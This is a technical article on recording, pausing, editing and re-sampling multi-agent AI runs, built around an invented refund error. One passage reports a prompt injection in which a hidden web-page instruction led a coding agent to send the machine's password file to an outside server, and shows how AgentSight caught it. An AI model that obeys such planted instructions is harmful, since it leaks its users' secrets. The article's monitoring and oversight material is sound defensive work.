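# Inspecting multi-agent AI systems while they run: pausing, editing state and re-sampling

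## Parts of a multi-agent run and the four ways to examine it

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language-model agents that work on one task by exchanging messages. Each agent has its own instructions and tools. Developers use these systems for programming, web research and customer service, and a single task can take dozens of messages before anyone sees an answer. To find where a wrong answer came from, a developer can record the run, pause it, edit part of it, or have a model generate again from a chosen point.

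### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model only turns text into more text, so ordinary software around it runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something, such as run a command or look up a record. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call.

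The model only writes the name of a tool and some arguments, and software runs the command. Until the software acts on that text, it is a pending tool call. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, *How the agent loop works*, describes hooks, which are pieces of the developer's own code that can block or change a call before it runs. If the software refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

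The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as "stateless generators", and Codex accordingly resends the whole conversation with each call, with the old prompt as the exact beginning of the new one. This helps anyone inspecting a run, because they can change a line in the prompt and send it again without the earlier version influencing the output.

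Some of a Codex conversation is encrypted, and a developer can send those parts back to the model but cannot read them. Many models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before an answer or action, and Codex receives this as a readable summary plus an encrypted block. When the conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can process in one call), Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted.

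### How one agent's words reach another

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code. Because the contexts are separate, the other agents can't see what one agent looks up until it reaches them through a message or a shared file.

In the most common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work, instructs the others and combines their results. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of this kind, with an Orchestrator and agents for writing code, executing it, reading files and browsing the web. All their messages go through a central queue. The software takes a message off the queue and hands it to the recipient, which may call its model, use a tool and send a message of its own. Other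 arrangements have less central direction. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (Anthropic, 2026) describes teams whose members claim tasks from a shared queue, and groups with no coordinator, in which every agent reads from and writes to a common store.

*Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026) gives a short working example of how agents receive messages. Each agent has an inbox. When an agent finishes a tool call, the software empties its inbox and adds the contents to the end of the tool's result, with a tag that names the sender. The model therefore receives another agent's message as extra text in its prompt. Which messages an agent receives after a tool call depends on timing. In Chen's printed run of three agents introducing themselves, the first helper sent its greeting and found its inbox empty. The second sent one a moment later and got the first helper's greeting along with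 the delivery receipt for its own.

Messages are also short, usually on purpose. Anthropic describes a support system in which one agent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history (a token is a word or piece of a word) and passes on the 50 to 100 that the next agent needs. The sample code sends the order number, status and purchase date. It leaves out the price, which the next agent doesn't need to help a customer whose device won't switch on but may need to handle a refund request.

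### A refund that goes wrong

In this invented example, an online shop has charged a customer twice for a $48 order, and the customer complains. Three agents handle the complaint: a Coordinator (the orchestrator), a Records agent and a Payments agent.

1. The Coordinator plans the work.
2. It asks Records for the order.
3. Records looks the order up and receives order number 480, amount $48.
4. Records reports "480".
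5. The Coordinator tells Payments to refund 480.
6. Payments proposes the call refund(480).
7. The call runs.
8. The Coordinator confirms the refund to the customer.

The customer gets $480 instead of $48. Step 7 does the harm, since that is where the money moves, but the mistake is at step 4. Records had both numbers in its context and passed on the order number with no label. By step 6 the information that would expose the error is out of reach: Payments has an instruction to refund 480 and has never received the figure $48. (One could grumble about the Coordinator as well, which asked for "the order" without naming the number it needed.)

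### State

State is everything that determines what happens next. Just before step 7, it includes the message histories of all three agents, the Coordinator's plan, the pending call, any messages still in the queue, and the settings (each agent's model, instructions and tools). It also includes the condition of the shop's database and the payment service. The conversation the customer sees is a small part of the state.

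Agents that work over days or weeks also have stored memory. Zhou and colleagues sort it into the working material of the current task, records of past runs, general knowledge, and facts about particular users. Any of these could affect the refund. For example, a saved note that this customer once received $480 back might make the wrong amount look normal.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for debugging agent teams, represents a run as a series of triples (a, m, σ), one per step. Here a is the active agent, m is its message, and σ is the information needed to restore the system at that step, such as earlier messages and browsing history. An ordinary chat log keeps only a and m, so a developer can read the run but can't restart it from the middle.

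A checkpoint is a saved copy of state from which a run can resume. Checkpoints are rarely complete. For their web-browsing agent, Epperson and colleagues save the page address and scroll position but not the scripts running in the page, judging that this returns the agent close enough to where it was. In the refund example, restoring the checkpoint from step 6 returns all three agents to their state at that step but does not recover the $480.

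### Why two runs of one task differ

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) and so on, in which each factor depends on all the tokens before it. A different draw early on shifts the odds for everything after. (Turning the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is, down to zero does not make runs identical in practice.)

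*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much runs with identical settings vary, using 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of the problems had a mix of successes and failures. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that such an agent can't do the task.

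Repeated runs differ more in the arguments of tool calls than in their order. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-type tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and their arguments 0.69. The differences in arguments were mostly harmless ("Alice" against "alice") and did not predict failure, whereas differences in the choice of tools did. This finding does not extend to the refund, where refund(48) and refund(480) use the same tool at the same point and the error is in the argument. Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, but even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so the first two steps were most of the run.

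A team of agents adds sources of variation beyond the randomness of the model. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, lists tools that return different results, workflows that take shape during the run, and automatic retries. The study ran 12 systems at least 20 times each. Which agents talked to which was fairly stable from run to run (an average overlap of 0.86), but the order in which they talked was less stable (0.65). A travel planner whose agents take turns in a fixed rotation scored a perfect 1.0 on both, which suggests that some of this instability comes from design choices.

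### Why ordinary debugging does not carry over

A conventional bug usually makes the program crash or throw an error, often near the fault. The same input usually reproduces the failure, and after the programmer fixes the bug, a test can usually compare the output with the one correct answer.

The refund run provides none of this. Every call in it is valid, the payment service reports success, and the run ends with a confirmation. *DoVer* studies failures of this kind, in which the system "executes without interruption yet produces incorrect or unsatisfactory results". A closing message from an agent means only that the loop has stopped. Epperson's team of agents exchanged 71 messages over a question about baseball statistics and 90 over one about the birthplaces of US presidents, and answered both incorrectly.

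Silent failures like these seem to be common. In the *MAESTRO* experiments, Ma and colleagues found that 75.17% of failures gave no error signal and showed up only when someone examined the output. Those runs used three system designs and small models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentage probably won't transfer to current systems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied a single personal-assistant system in daily use, which had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the tests and checks mostly kept passing. One system is weak evidence for a general rate, but it shows that thousands of tests can pass while missing such failures. Wu considers failures most dangerous when the model turns an error into fluent, plausible text and delivers it to the user.

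*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds two difficulties. Many different replies to the same request can be acceptable, so a test can't just compare the output with a stored answer. And a bad decision early in a run may have no visible effect until many steps later. Randomness makes both worse. Suppose a developer adds a line to the Records agent's instructions, runs the refund again and gets $48. The line may have helped, or Records might have included the amount this time without it.

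### Record, pause, edit, re-sample

Recording produces a trace, the time-ordered record of a run's model calls, tool calls and messages. It shows what happened and what each agent had in its context at the time. A developer reading back from step 7 finds 480 in the Coordinator's instruction, then in the report from Records, and finally in the lookup result, where it is labelled as an order number. People usually make a failure attribution this way, identifying the agent and the step responsible. *DoVer* (Ma et al.) argues that an attribution based only on a log is an untested hypothesis. In the refund example, the trace shows that the wrong number came from step 4, but it can't show that a better report at that step would have led to the right refund.

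Pausing holds the run between two steps so that a reviewer can see what is about to happen. It is the only one of the four operations that can prevent the harm, provided the pause comes between steps 6 and 7. The reviewer needs to see more than the call itself, because refund(480) looks reasonable without the $48 next to it.

Editing tests what would have happened if one part of the run had been different. The developer returns to a checkpoint, makes a deliberate change (an intervention), and has the rest of the run generated anew. In the refund example, the developer would change step 4 to read "order 480, amount $48" and keep steps 1 to 3 exactly as they were. If no checkpoint exists, the software can use replay, which rebuilds the earlier steps from recorded results without calling the model again. The new continuation is called a branch, and the developer keeps it beside the original.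 An edit can introduce off-policy text, which appears in a model's context as its own but which the model would be unlikely to have written there. The model's behaviour after such text may be a poor guide to its behaviour otherwise.

Re-sampling means having the model generate again from the same point to see how often a given outcome occurs. If nothing has been changed, this is an unedited re-run. An edited branch is hard to interpret without several unedited re-runs for comparison. Suppose the edited branch refunds $48. If ten unedited re-runs from just after step 4 all pay $480, the edit very likely caused the change. If eight of the ten pay $48, because the Coordinator usually asks what "480" refers to, the original run was unlucky and the edit explains little. The starting point also matters, because re-runs from before step 4 measure how often Records leaves out the amount, while re-runs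 from after it measure how often the other two agents recover when it does.

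## Recording prompts, memory, messages and tool calls

A developer has to turn on recording before a run starts, because any prompts the software doesn't save are lost. Some agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) include the recording code, called instrumentation, while others rely on outside tools, according to OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common format for records of running software, so that tools from different vendors can read them.

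### Spans and their parents

Instrumentation wraps each operation. When the Records agent calls its model, the wrapper saves the start time, passes the request on and saves the end time when the reply arrives. This produces a span, the record of one timed step. A span has a name, a start time, an end time, a status and a set of named fields. It also has identifiers for itself, the whole trace and its parent, which is the span it ran inside. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree.

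An agent system produces one span for each agent invocation, model call and tool call. The refund run from the first section has twelve spans. Below, `chat` is a model call, and the numbers are the example's steps.

```
invoke_agent Coordinator
├─ chat                         1–2  asks Records for the order
├─ invoke_agent Records
│  ├─ chat                           proposes find_order
│  ├─ execute_tool find_order   3    result: order number 480, amount $48
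│  └─ chat                      4    replies "480"
├─ chat                         5    tells Payments to refund 480
├─ invoke_agent Payments
│  ├─ chat                      6    proposes refund(480)
│  ├─ execute_tool refund       7    result: success
│  └─ chat                           reports that the refund went through
└─ chat                         8    confirms the refund to the customer
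```

If all three agents run in one program, the instrumentation can track the current span automatically. If they run on different machines, the sender has to attach the trace context (the trace identifier and its own span identifier) to the message, and the receiver has to use the sender's span as the parent of its own. If a message queue or another framework drops this context, the receiving agent starts a new trace, and the refund run is recorded as unconnected trees.

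*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system whose agents keep separate logs. The orchestrator runs on Google's ADK framework and the specialist agents on LangGraph. Five of the six agents record their model calls and tool calls, but anyone following a request has to join their logs first. The paper suggests passing the trace context over Agent2Agent, the protocol the agents use to send each other tasks.

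Joining logs by hand is easy for one refund but becomes tedious when there are many. The Payments log starts with an instruction to refund 480 and has no link to the lookup that produced the number. Matching entries by time can combine records from different complaints when the shop is handling several at once or when two machines' clocks disagree. A shared conversation identifier groups all the spans of one complaint but doesn't show which message led to which call.

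A shared identifier also needs an agreed name so that different tools can read it. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, used ad hoc tags to link calls by an agent and its sub-agents. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* reports that every dashboard and debugger had to decode these tags for itself, and that one update had added a tag that no existing viewer could read. It proposes using OpenTelemetry's standard field instead.

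A span also has only one parent. This works well when an orchestrator hands out tasks, but poorly when agents have inboxes and a single model call may follow messages from several senders. OpenTelemetry's general format allows extra links between spans for such cases.

### The OpenTelemetry fields

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, its lists of agreed names, are still unfinished for generative AI. Version 1.41, from spring 2026, was the last to define the generative AI conventions alongside the project's others. Version 1.42 moved them to their own repository in June (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that on August 21 the new repository still had no official release and its contents were still marked "Development".

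The main fields below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a version slightly older than 1.41.

| What the field holds | Field name | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of step | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Yes |
| Agent's name, identifier, version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | If available |
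| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | If available |
| Model requested, model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | If available |
| Tokens in and out | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | If available |
| Tool and call identifier | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | If available |
| Agent's instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
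| Messages to the model, and its reply | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| Descriptions of the available tools | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | No |
| Tool arguments and results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |

The two model fields can differ because a dated version of a model may answer a request for a general name such as "gpt-4". Re-running the step later requires the dated version's name.

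By default, a trace has no message content. Under the conventions, instrumentation authors "SHOULD NOT" capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because these are often large and may be sensitive. In the refund example, the default trace is the tree above without its right-hand column. A developer would see three agents, a lookup, a refund and no errors, but neither 480 nor $48. They can investigate this kind of failure only if someone turned on content capture beforehand.

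Recording message content makes traces grow quickly because an agent resends the whole conversation with each model call, so each span repeats everything in the previous one. If each of n calls adds k tokens, the recorded inputs total k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n + 1)/2 tokens. For example, 100 calls that add 1,000 tokens each produce a conversation of 100,000 tokens but about 5 million tokens of recorded inputs.

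Version 1.37 of the conventions reorganised the chat history and replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the version history in a post by Greptime (2026), a database company. Under the conventions, existing instrumentation should keep emitting the old names until a developer sets the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to request the new ones. In a team that mixes frameworks, a search on the new field would miss the agents that still use the old one, without warning.

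Version 1.41 added a span for a whole workflow and a count of reasoning tokens. The count doesn't include the reasoning itself, which providers often hide or summarise. The slightly older documentation has operation names for model calls, tool calls, agent invocations and retrieval from a data store, among others, but none for saving a memory or for a message waiting in a queue. If an agent saves memories through a tool, the saves appear as ordinary tool calls.

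A pending tool call has no span of its own either. It appears in the model's reply if content recording is on, and the `execute_tool` span follows only when the software runs the call. If a reviewer refuses the call, that span may never appear, so someone who searches only the tool spans may miss the calls that reviewers stopped, which are often the interesting ones. OpenTelemetry's standard software also normally sends a span only after it has ended, so the Payments invocation won't be on the dashboard while a reviewer is still considering refund(480).

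### What the operating system can add

A trace recorded inside the application stops at the tool call. When a coding agent runs a script, the trace can show the command and the text it returned, but not any other programs the script started, files it read or servers it contacted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says of application-level tracing tools that "a single shell command escapes their view".

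AgentSight records an agent from the outside using eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. One program attaches to the encryption library the agent uses and copies prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps only data from the agent and the processes descended from it.

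AgentSight then tries to match each action to the model reply that led to it. It tracks which process started which, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matches text, such as a filename that occurs in both. A second language model reads the combined record and writes an assessment. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send the machine's password file to an outside server while building a program. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the trace a likely attack.

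Zheng and colleagues report that AgentSight adds less than 3% overhead. That figure is an average of 2.9% over three tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent: 3.4% for studying a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without, and did not report the spread between runs. The code-writing difference is 1.1 seconds on a 22.5-second task, which a slightly longer model reply could explain. The overhead looks small, but three runs are too few to measure it to a fraction of a percent.

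AgentSight is useful for teams of agents because it can reveal interactions that bypass messages. When six coding agents worked on one repository, it recorded 3,153 events after merging, which showed that the interface and testing agents sometimes blocked each other over locked files. An application trace might show only slow tool calls and retries. But timing is weak evidence when several agents act within the same half-second, and these case studies don't report a false-alarm rate.

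AgentSight also records only what happens on the machine it runs on. In the refund example, it would capture the model's reply proposing refund(480) and a connection to the payment service, but nothing that happened inside that service. OpenTelemetry has its own eBPF tool for Linux applications, which reached version 1.0.0 in October 2026 (OpenTelemetry, 2026). According to the October edition of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News*, the tool can add trace context to logs that programs already write, so some teams might not have to join logs by hand.

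### Checking what a record contains

Many coding agents also keep a log of each session. A Claude Code log holds user and assistant text, reasoning, tool calls and results, calls to sub-agents, the points where the software shortened the history, and directives the software inserted (Zhang and Agrawala, 2026, *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis*). The table compares such a log with the other two kinds of record.

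| | OpenTelemetry spans | Claude Code session log | AgentSight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt as sent | If switched on; may be truncated | The conversation, with inserted directives | In the decrypted traffic |
| Memory reads and writes | Reads as retrievals; no operation for writes | Where the agent uses a tool for them | File access, if memory is in local files |
| Pending tool calls | In the model's reply, if switched on | As a call with no result yet | In the model's reply |
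| Queued messages | No operation | Has queue records | Only once they are in a prompt |
| Programs a tool starts | No | Only what the tool returns | Yes |

Agent frameworks vary in how much they expose of prompts, memory, messages and tool calls. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that frameworks such as CrewAI, LangGraph and AutoGen have no agreed set of basic concepts, and that one framework's tooling cannot audit an authorisation policy written for another. The instrumentation's output can also differ from what the conventions prescribe.

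To check what the installed version records, a developer can put a different nonsense phrase in each of four places: the agent's instructions, a stored memory, a message sent while the recipient is busy, and an argument of a tool call that a reviewer then refuses. After the run, the developer searches the trace for each phrase. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade, because a gap in a trace is easy to misread. As OpenTelemetry wrote in a November 2026 post, an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

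### A log to read and a log to resume from

A log that shows what each agent received, wrote and did is enough for a person to follow a run. Resuming the run requires its whole state, including details a reader rarely needs, such as the exact model version and the identifiers of pending calls. Resuming a Codex conversation even requires its encrypted parts, which a person can't read.

Making a log more readable can remove the data needed to resume a run. Zhang and Agrawala's program, VCC, turns raw Claude Code logs into a readable transcript and discards records with no conversational content, including queue records and snapshots of file history. This is sensible for reading, but anyone who kept only the transcript would lose material for restoring the queue or the files. VCC also removes reminders that Claude Code inserted into the conversation, which can matter even to a reader because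 the model may have acted on one. It is safer to keep the raw log and generate readable versions from it.

Many research logs can be read but not replayed, and *DoVer* found this was true of published failure logs. In production, operators also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to estimate average cost or speed, but it may well omit a specific failure that someone needs to inspect, such as a refund that went wrong.

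### Secrets and personal data

A trace that records content can include customers' addresses, passwords from a configuration file that an agent opened, and whatever people typed into the chat. The OpenTelemetry conventions describe three options. The default is to record no content. Developers can instead put content directly on the spans, which the conventions describe as best suited to settings such as pre-production testing. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, the conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span, so that the content and the spans can have different access rules.

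Redaction can happen at two points. The first is inside the agent's own process, where the conventions describe a hook, a piece of the developer's code that can alter messages before the instrumentation writes them to a span. The second is the Collector, OpenTelemetry's relay between applications and storage. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, notes that spans that follow the conventions automatically pass through any redaction rules a company already has there. By then, however, any secrets in the messages have left the agent's process. Neither method covers AgentSight, which copies the traffic separately. AgentSight's records need at least as much protection as the application's, because decrypted requests to a model service normally include the access key as well.

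Redaction is harder for agents than in ordinary logging for two reasons. Secrets appear in free text as well as in labelled fields, so a rule that blanks a field called "password" won't catch a password in a tool's output. Each model call also resends the conversation, so an address from one lookup appears in the recorded prompt of every later call by that agent, and deleting it from the lookup span leaves those copies in place.

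Redaction can also destroy evidence. A rule that masks every number in the refund trace would protect the customer but hide that 480 was an order number and 48 the amount. A better rule replaces each sensitive value with a consistent substitute of the same kind, so readers can still follow it from agent to agent. The altered text is still unsuitable for re-sampling, because the model would receive a different prompt. Teams that want to re-run failures therefore need to keep the originals in restricted storage, with a deletion date.

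### Searching a trace too long to read

Searching for errors finds nothing when a failure is silent, as with the refund. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that methods that look for abnormal patterns in system logs are inadequate for failures specific to agents. A better starting point is the wrong value in the final result.

A single coding session can exceed ten thousand lines, with tool results taking up most of the text. VCC produces three views of the same log. The short view shows the conversation with one line per tool call, the full view shows the complete transcript, and the search view shows only matching passages. VCC assigns line numbers before it creates the views, so a line reference in the short or search view points to the same line in the full view.

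The search view also labels each match by role, such as tool call, tool result or assistant text. In the refund trace, a search for "480" would therefore distinguish the lookup result from the messages that repeated the number. A plain text search would find the same lines but not show which were instructions and which were facts from the database.

Zhang and Agrawala tested whether the format helps a model that reads traces. An agent worked through 90 practice tasks in simulated apps twice, and after each attempt a second model read the trace and wrote lessons in a memory file. The agent then used the file on two sets of new tasks, one of 168 and one of 416. When both models were Claude Opus, the second model used 22.1 million tokens with raw logs and 7.6 million with VCC's views. The saving was smaller with other models, and the smallest was a little under half.

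The agent's success rate rose by 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points across six comparisons (for Opus on the smaller set, from 92.9% to 94.0%). Each final test was run only once, and agents vary enough between identical runs that a one-point gain could be luck, although the rate rose in all six comparisons. The experiment measured how useful the lessons were, which is not quite the same as whether the reader had found the step that went wrong.

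## Pausing a run while agents are working

Developers can arrange a pause between steps 6 and 7 of the refund run, before any money moves, in several ways.

### Five ways to stop a run

LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, runs agents as a graph of steps called nodes, which developers write in ordinary code. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes how to stop a run with breakpoints, which a developer sets in advance, or with interrupts, which the code in a node raises. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* covers requiring approval for tool calls in the Agents SDK, the company's library for building agents. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which lets a developer step through the message queue one message at a time. CloudWeGo's *Interrupt & CheckPoint使用手册* (user manual) describes how to manually stop a run in Eino, another agent framework.

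| Way to stop | Saved state | What the person sees | How the run resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint before or after a node (LangGraph) | The graph's state between two nodes | That state, with no question attached | The developer invokes the graph with no input, and it runs to the next breakpoint |
| Interrupt (LangGraph) | The graph's state, without the unfinished node's local variables | Whatever the code passes to the reviewer | The reviewer's answer goes in, and the node starts again |
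| Approval gate (Agents SDK) | The run's state, with the pending call | The agent's name, the tool and its arguments | The reviewer approves or rejects, and the same run continues |
| Message stepping (AGDebugger) | Every agent's state before each message | Past messages and the next one in the queue | The developer steps once more or presses play |
| Manual stop (Eino) | A checkpoint of the graph | Whatever the application displays | The graph continues and re-runs unfinished tasks |

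Breakpoints are for debugging and stop the run every time it reaches them. For human approval, LangChain recommends interrupts, which can depend on a condition, such as a refund above $100. Stepping gives the closest control, but stepping through a 71-message run is slow. During the pause, a developer using AGDebugger can also send a new message to one agent or all of them. A manual stop doesn't require anyone to predict where the trouble will be, but someone has to notice it in time, and steps 6 and 7 of the refund may be a fraction of a second apart.

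### LangGraph's interrupt in detail

An interrupt takes five steps:

1. Code inside a node calls `interrupt()` with some data for the reviewer, such as the proposed action.
2. The function raises an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. It travels up to LangGraph's runtime, the software that runs the graph.
3. The runtime saves the graph's state under a thread ID, passes the data to the application and waits, indefinitely if necessary.
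4. The application invokes the graph again with the same thread ID and the reviewer's answer.
5. The runtime starts the interrupted node again from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer, and the code after it runs.

Because of step 5, anything the node does before the interrupt happens twice. A simplified node for the Payments agent shows the problem:

```python
def payments(state):
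    call = propose_refund(state)      # model call: runs twice
    email_customer("Refund pending")  # runs twice
    approved = interrupt({"proposed": call})
    if approved:
        pay(call)                     # runs after approval
```

The customer gets two emails, but the repeated model call is a more serious problem because the second reply may differ from the first. A reviewer could approve `refund(48)`, and the model could then propose `refund(480)`, which the code would pay because `approved` is true. The safer design uses three nodes. The first calls the model and stores the proposed call in the graph's state, the second contains only the interrupt, and the third pays the stored refund. In a forum post, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a team using LangGraph complained that splitting nodes this way felt like needless extra structure. They had found an internal flag that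 marks a resumed node, but it also switches on when LangGraph retries a node after an error, so they judged it unsuitable for production code.

Splitting the node doesn't remove every risk of paying twice. LangChain notes that a retry can repeat the payment if the third node pays and then crashes before it finishes. The usual protection is to send a unique identifier with each refund, so that the payment service treats a second request with the same identifier as a duplicate.

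Three other mistakes follow from the same mechanism. Code that catches all exceptions will also catch the interrupt, so the run carries on without pausing. If a node has several interrupts, LangGraph matches answers to them by position, so if the code skips the first question on the second pass, the first answer can go to the next question. A "yes" to "Have you verified the customer?" could then approve the refund. And if the Coordinator's node calls Payments as a function, an interrupt inside Payments also makes the Coordinator's node start again, repeating any model call it made before calling Payments.

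An approval also doesn't carry over when a developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint. LangChain documents that interrupts fire again whenever a run restarts from a point before them.

### Approval gates in two other frameworks

In the Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When a model proposes a call to that tool, the SDK returns the call in a list of interruptions, along with a state that the application can store. The application approves or rejects each item and resumes the run from that state. The stored state includes the pending call, so the approval applies to the call the reviewer saw. This also works when the call comes from an agent nested inside another.

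By default, an approval covers one call, which the SDK identifies by its call ID. OpenAI also provides an option to approve all calls to the same tool for the rest of the run. If a reviewer used it on a correct $20 refund, a later $480 refund would go through without another approval request. The SDK's automatic checks, called guardrails, can also miss calls when several agents work together. Input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer, so neither would check a call by Payments, which runs between them. OpenAI recommends putting the check on the tool itself.

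Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, adds a deadline. In its *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, the workflow pauses only if it classifies the proposed action as risky, and it uses no computing power while it waits. If nobody answers in time, it cancels the action, whereas LangGraph would wait forever. For a refund, cancelling seems the better default, since a late refund is easier to fix than a wrong one.

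### Pausing agents that run in parallel

When several agents work at once, pausing one leaves the others running. Two LangGraph nodes can raise interrupts at the same time, and the application has to return each answer with the ID of the interrupt it answers.

A pause may also come before a call has finished. The software can stop waiting for a model's reply and request another later, though the new reply may be different. Payments are harder to interrupt safely, because the payment service may complete a refund after the agent's software has stopped waiting for it. Eino's manual stop waits for running tasks by default. A developer can set a maximum wait, after which Eino forces the stop and re-runs the unfinished tasks when the run resumes. If a refund takes longer than that, the customer could get it twice, so a time limit is safer for lookups than for payments.

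Messages between agents can also make the saved copies of their states inconsistent with each other. Suppose the Coordinator holds $300 of a $500 refund budget, Payments holds the other $200, and the Coordinator transfers $20 to Payments by message. If the software copies the Coordinator's state before the transfer and Payments' state after it arrives, the copies add up to $520. If it copies the Coordinator after the transfer and Payments before it arrives, they add up to $480. Each copy is accurate, but together they describe a state the team was never in. A run resumed from the first pair could send the same $20 again, and a run resumed from the second would lose it.

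### Consistent snapshots

A snapshot is consistent if every message it records as received is also recorded as sent. To resume from it, the software also needs the messages in transit. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives a way to collect both without stopping the system, provided that messages between any two parties arrive reliably and in order. The method uses a special message called a marker:

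1. The agent that starts the snapshot saves its state and sends a marker to every agent it can message, before sending anything else.
2. When another agent receives its first marker, it saves its own state and sends markers in the same way.
3. After saving its state, each agent also saves any message that arrives from another agent ahead of that agent's marker. These messages were in transit.

The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker from each agent that can message it. With two agents and the $500 budget, it could go like this:

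| Event | Coordinator holds | Payments holds | Added to the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator saves its state and sends a marker | $300 | $200 | Coordinator: $300 |
| Coordinator sends $20 | $280 | $200 | |
| Payments sends $50 | $280 | $150 | |
| Marker reaches Payments, which saves its state and sends a marker back | $280 | $150 | Payments: $150 |
| The $20 reaches Payments | $280 | $170 | |
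| The $50 reaches the Coordinator | $330 | $170 | In transit: $50 |
| Payments' marker reaches the Coordinator | $330 | $170 | Complete |

The snapshot adds up to $300 + $150 + $50 = $500, but the agents never held $300 and $150 at the same moment, because the Coordinator was down to $280 before Payments sent anything. The saved state was still possible, because the run would have passed through it if Payments had sent its $50 first. Chandy and Lamport proved the general result that the system could have reached the saved state from its state at the start of the snapshot, and could then have gone on to its state at the end.

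The software around the agents would handle the markers, so the models wouldn't have to. But a payment service won't pass markers on, and agents that share files can exchange information without sending a message. For a small team, it is usually simpler to stop delivering messages, wait for running calls to finish, and save every agent's state together with the message queue.

### The outside world keeps moving

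A pause stops only the agents' software. Meanwhile, login sessions expire, prices change and other customers buy the last item in stock. The wait can be long. Cloudflare, whose platform runs agents, lists "months or years" as the typical wait for one of its approval mechanisms.

In the refund example, an employee might refund the $48 by hand while the approval request is still waiting for an answer. Even a correct refund(48), if approved afterwards, would pay the customer a second time. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock and policies after a long interrupt, before taking any action that depends on them. If the facts have changed, the software should request a new approval, because the reviewer approved the payment based on the old ones.

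### Who should trigger the pause

A person can review every sensitive call, but people stop paying attention when there are too many prompts, a problem called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic included one clearly dangerous command among each session's prompts, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

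Anthropic was testing its own product against the alternative, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have already been the fastest clickers. Still, other evidence is consistent with the general pattern. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time.

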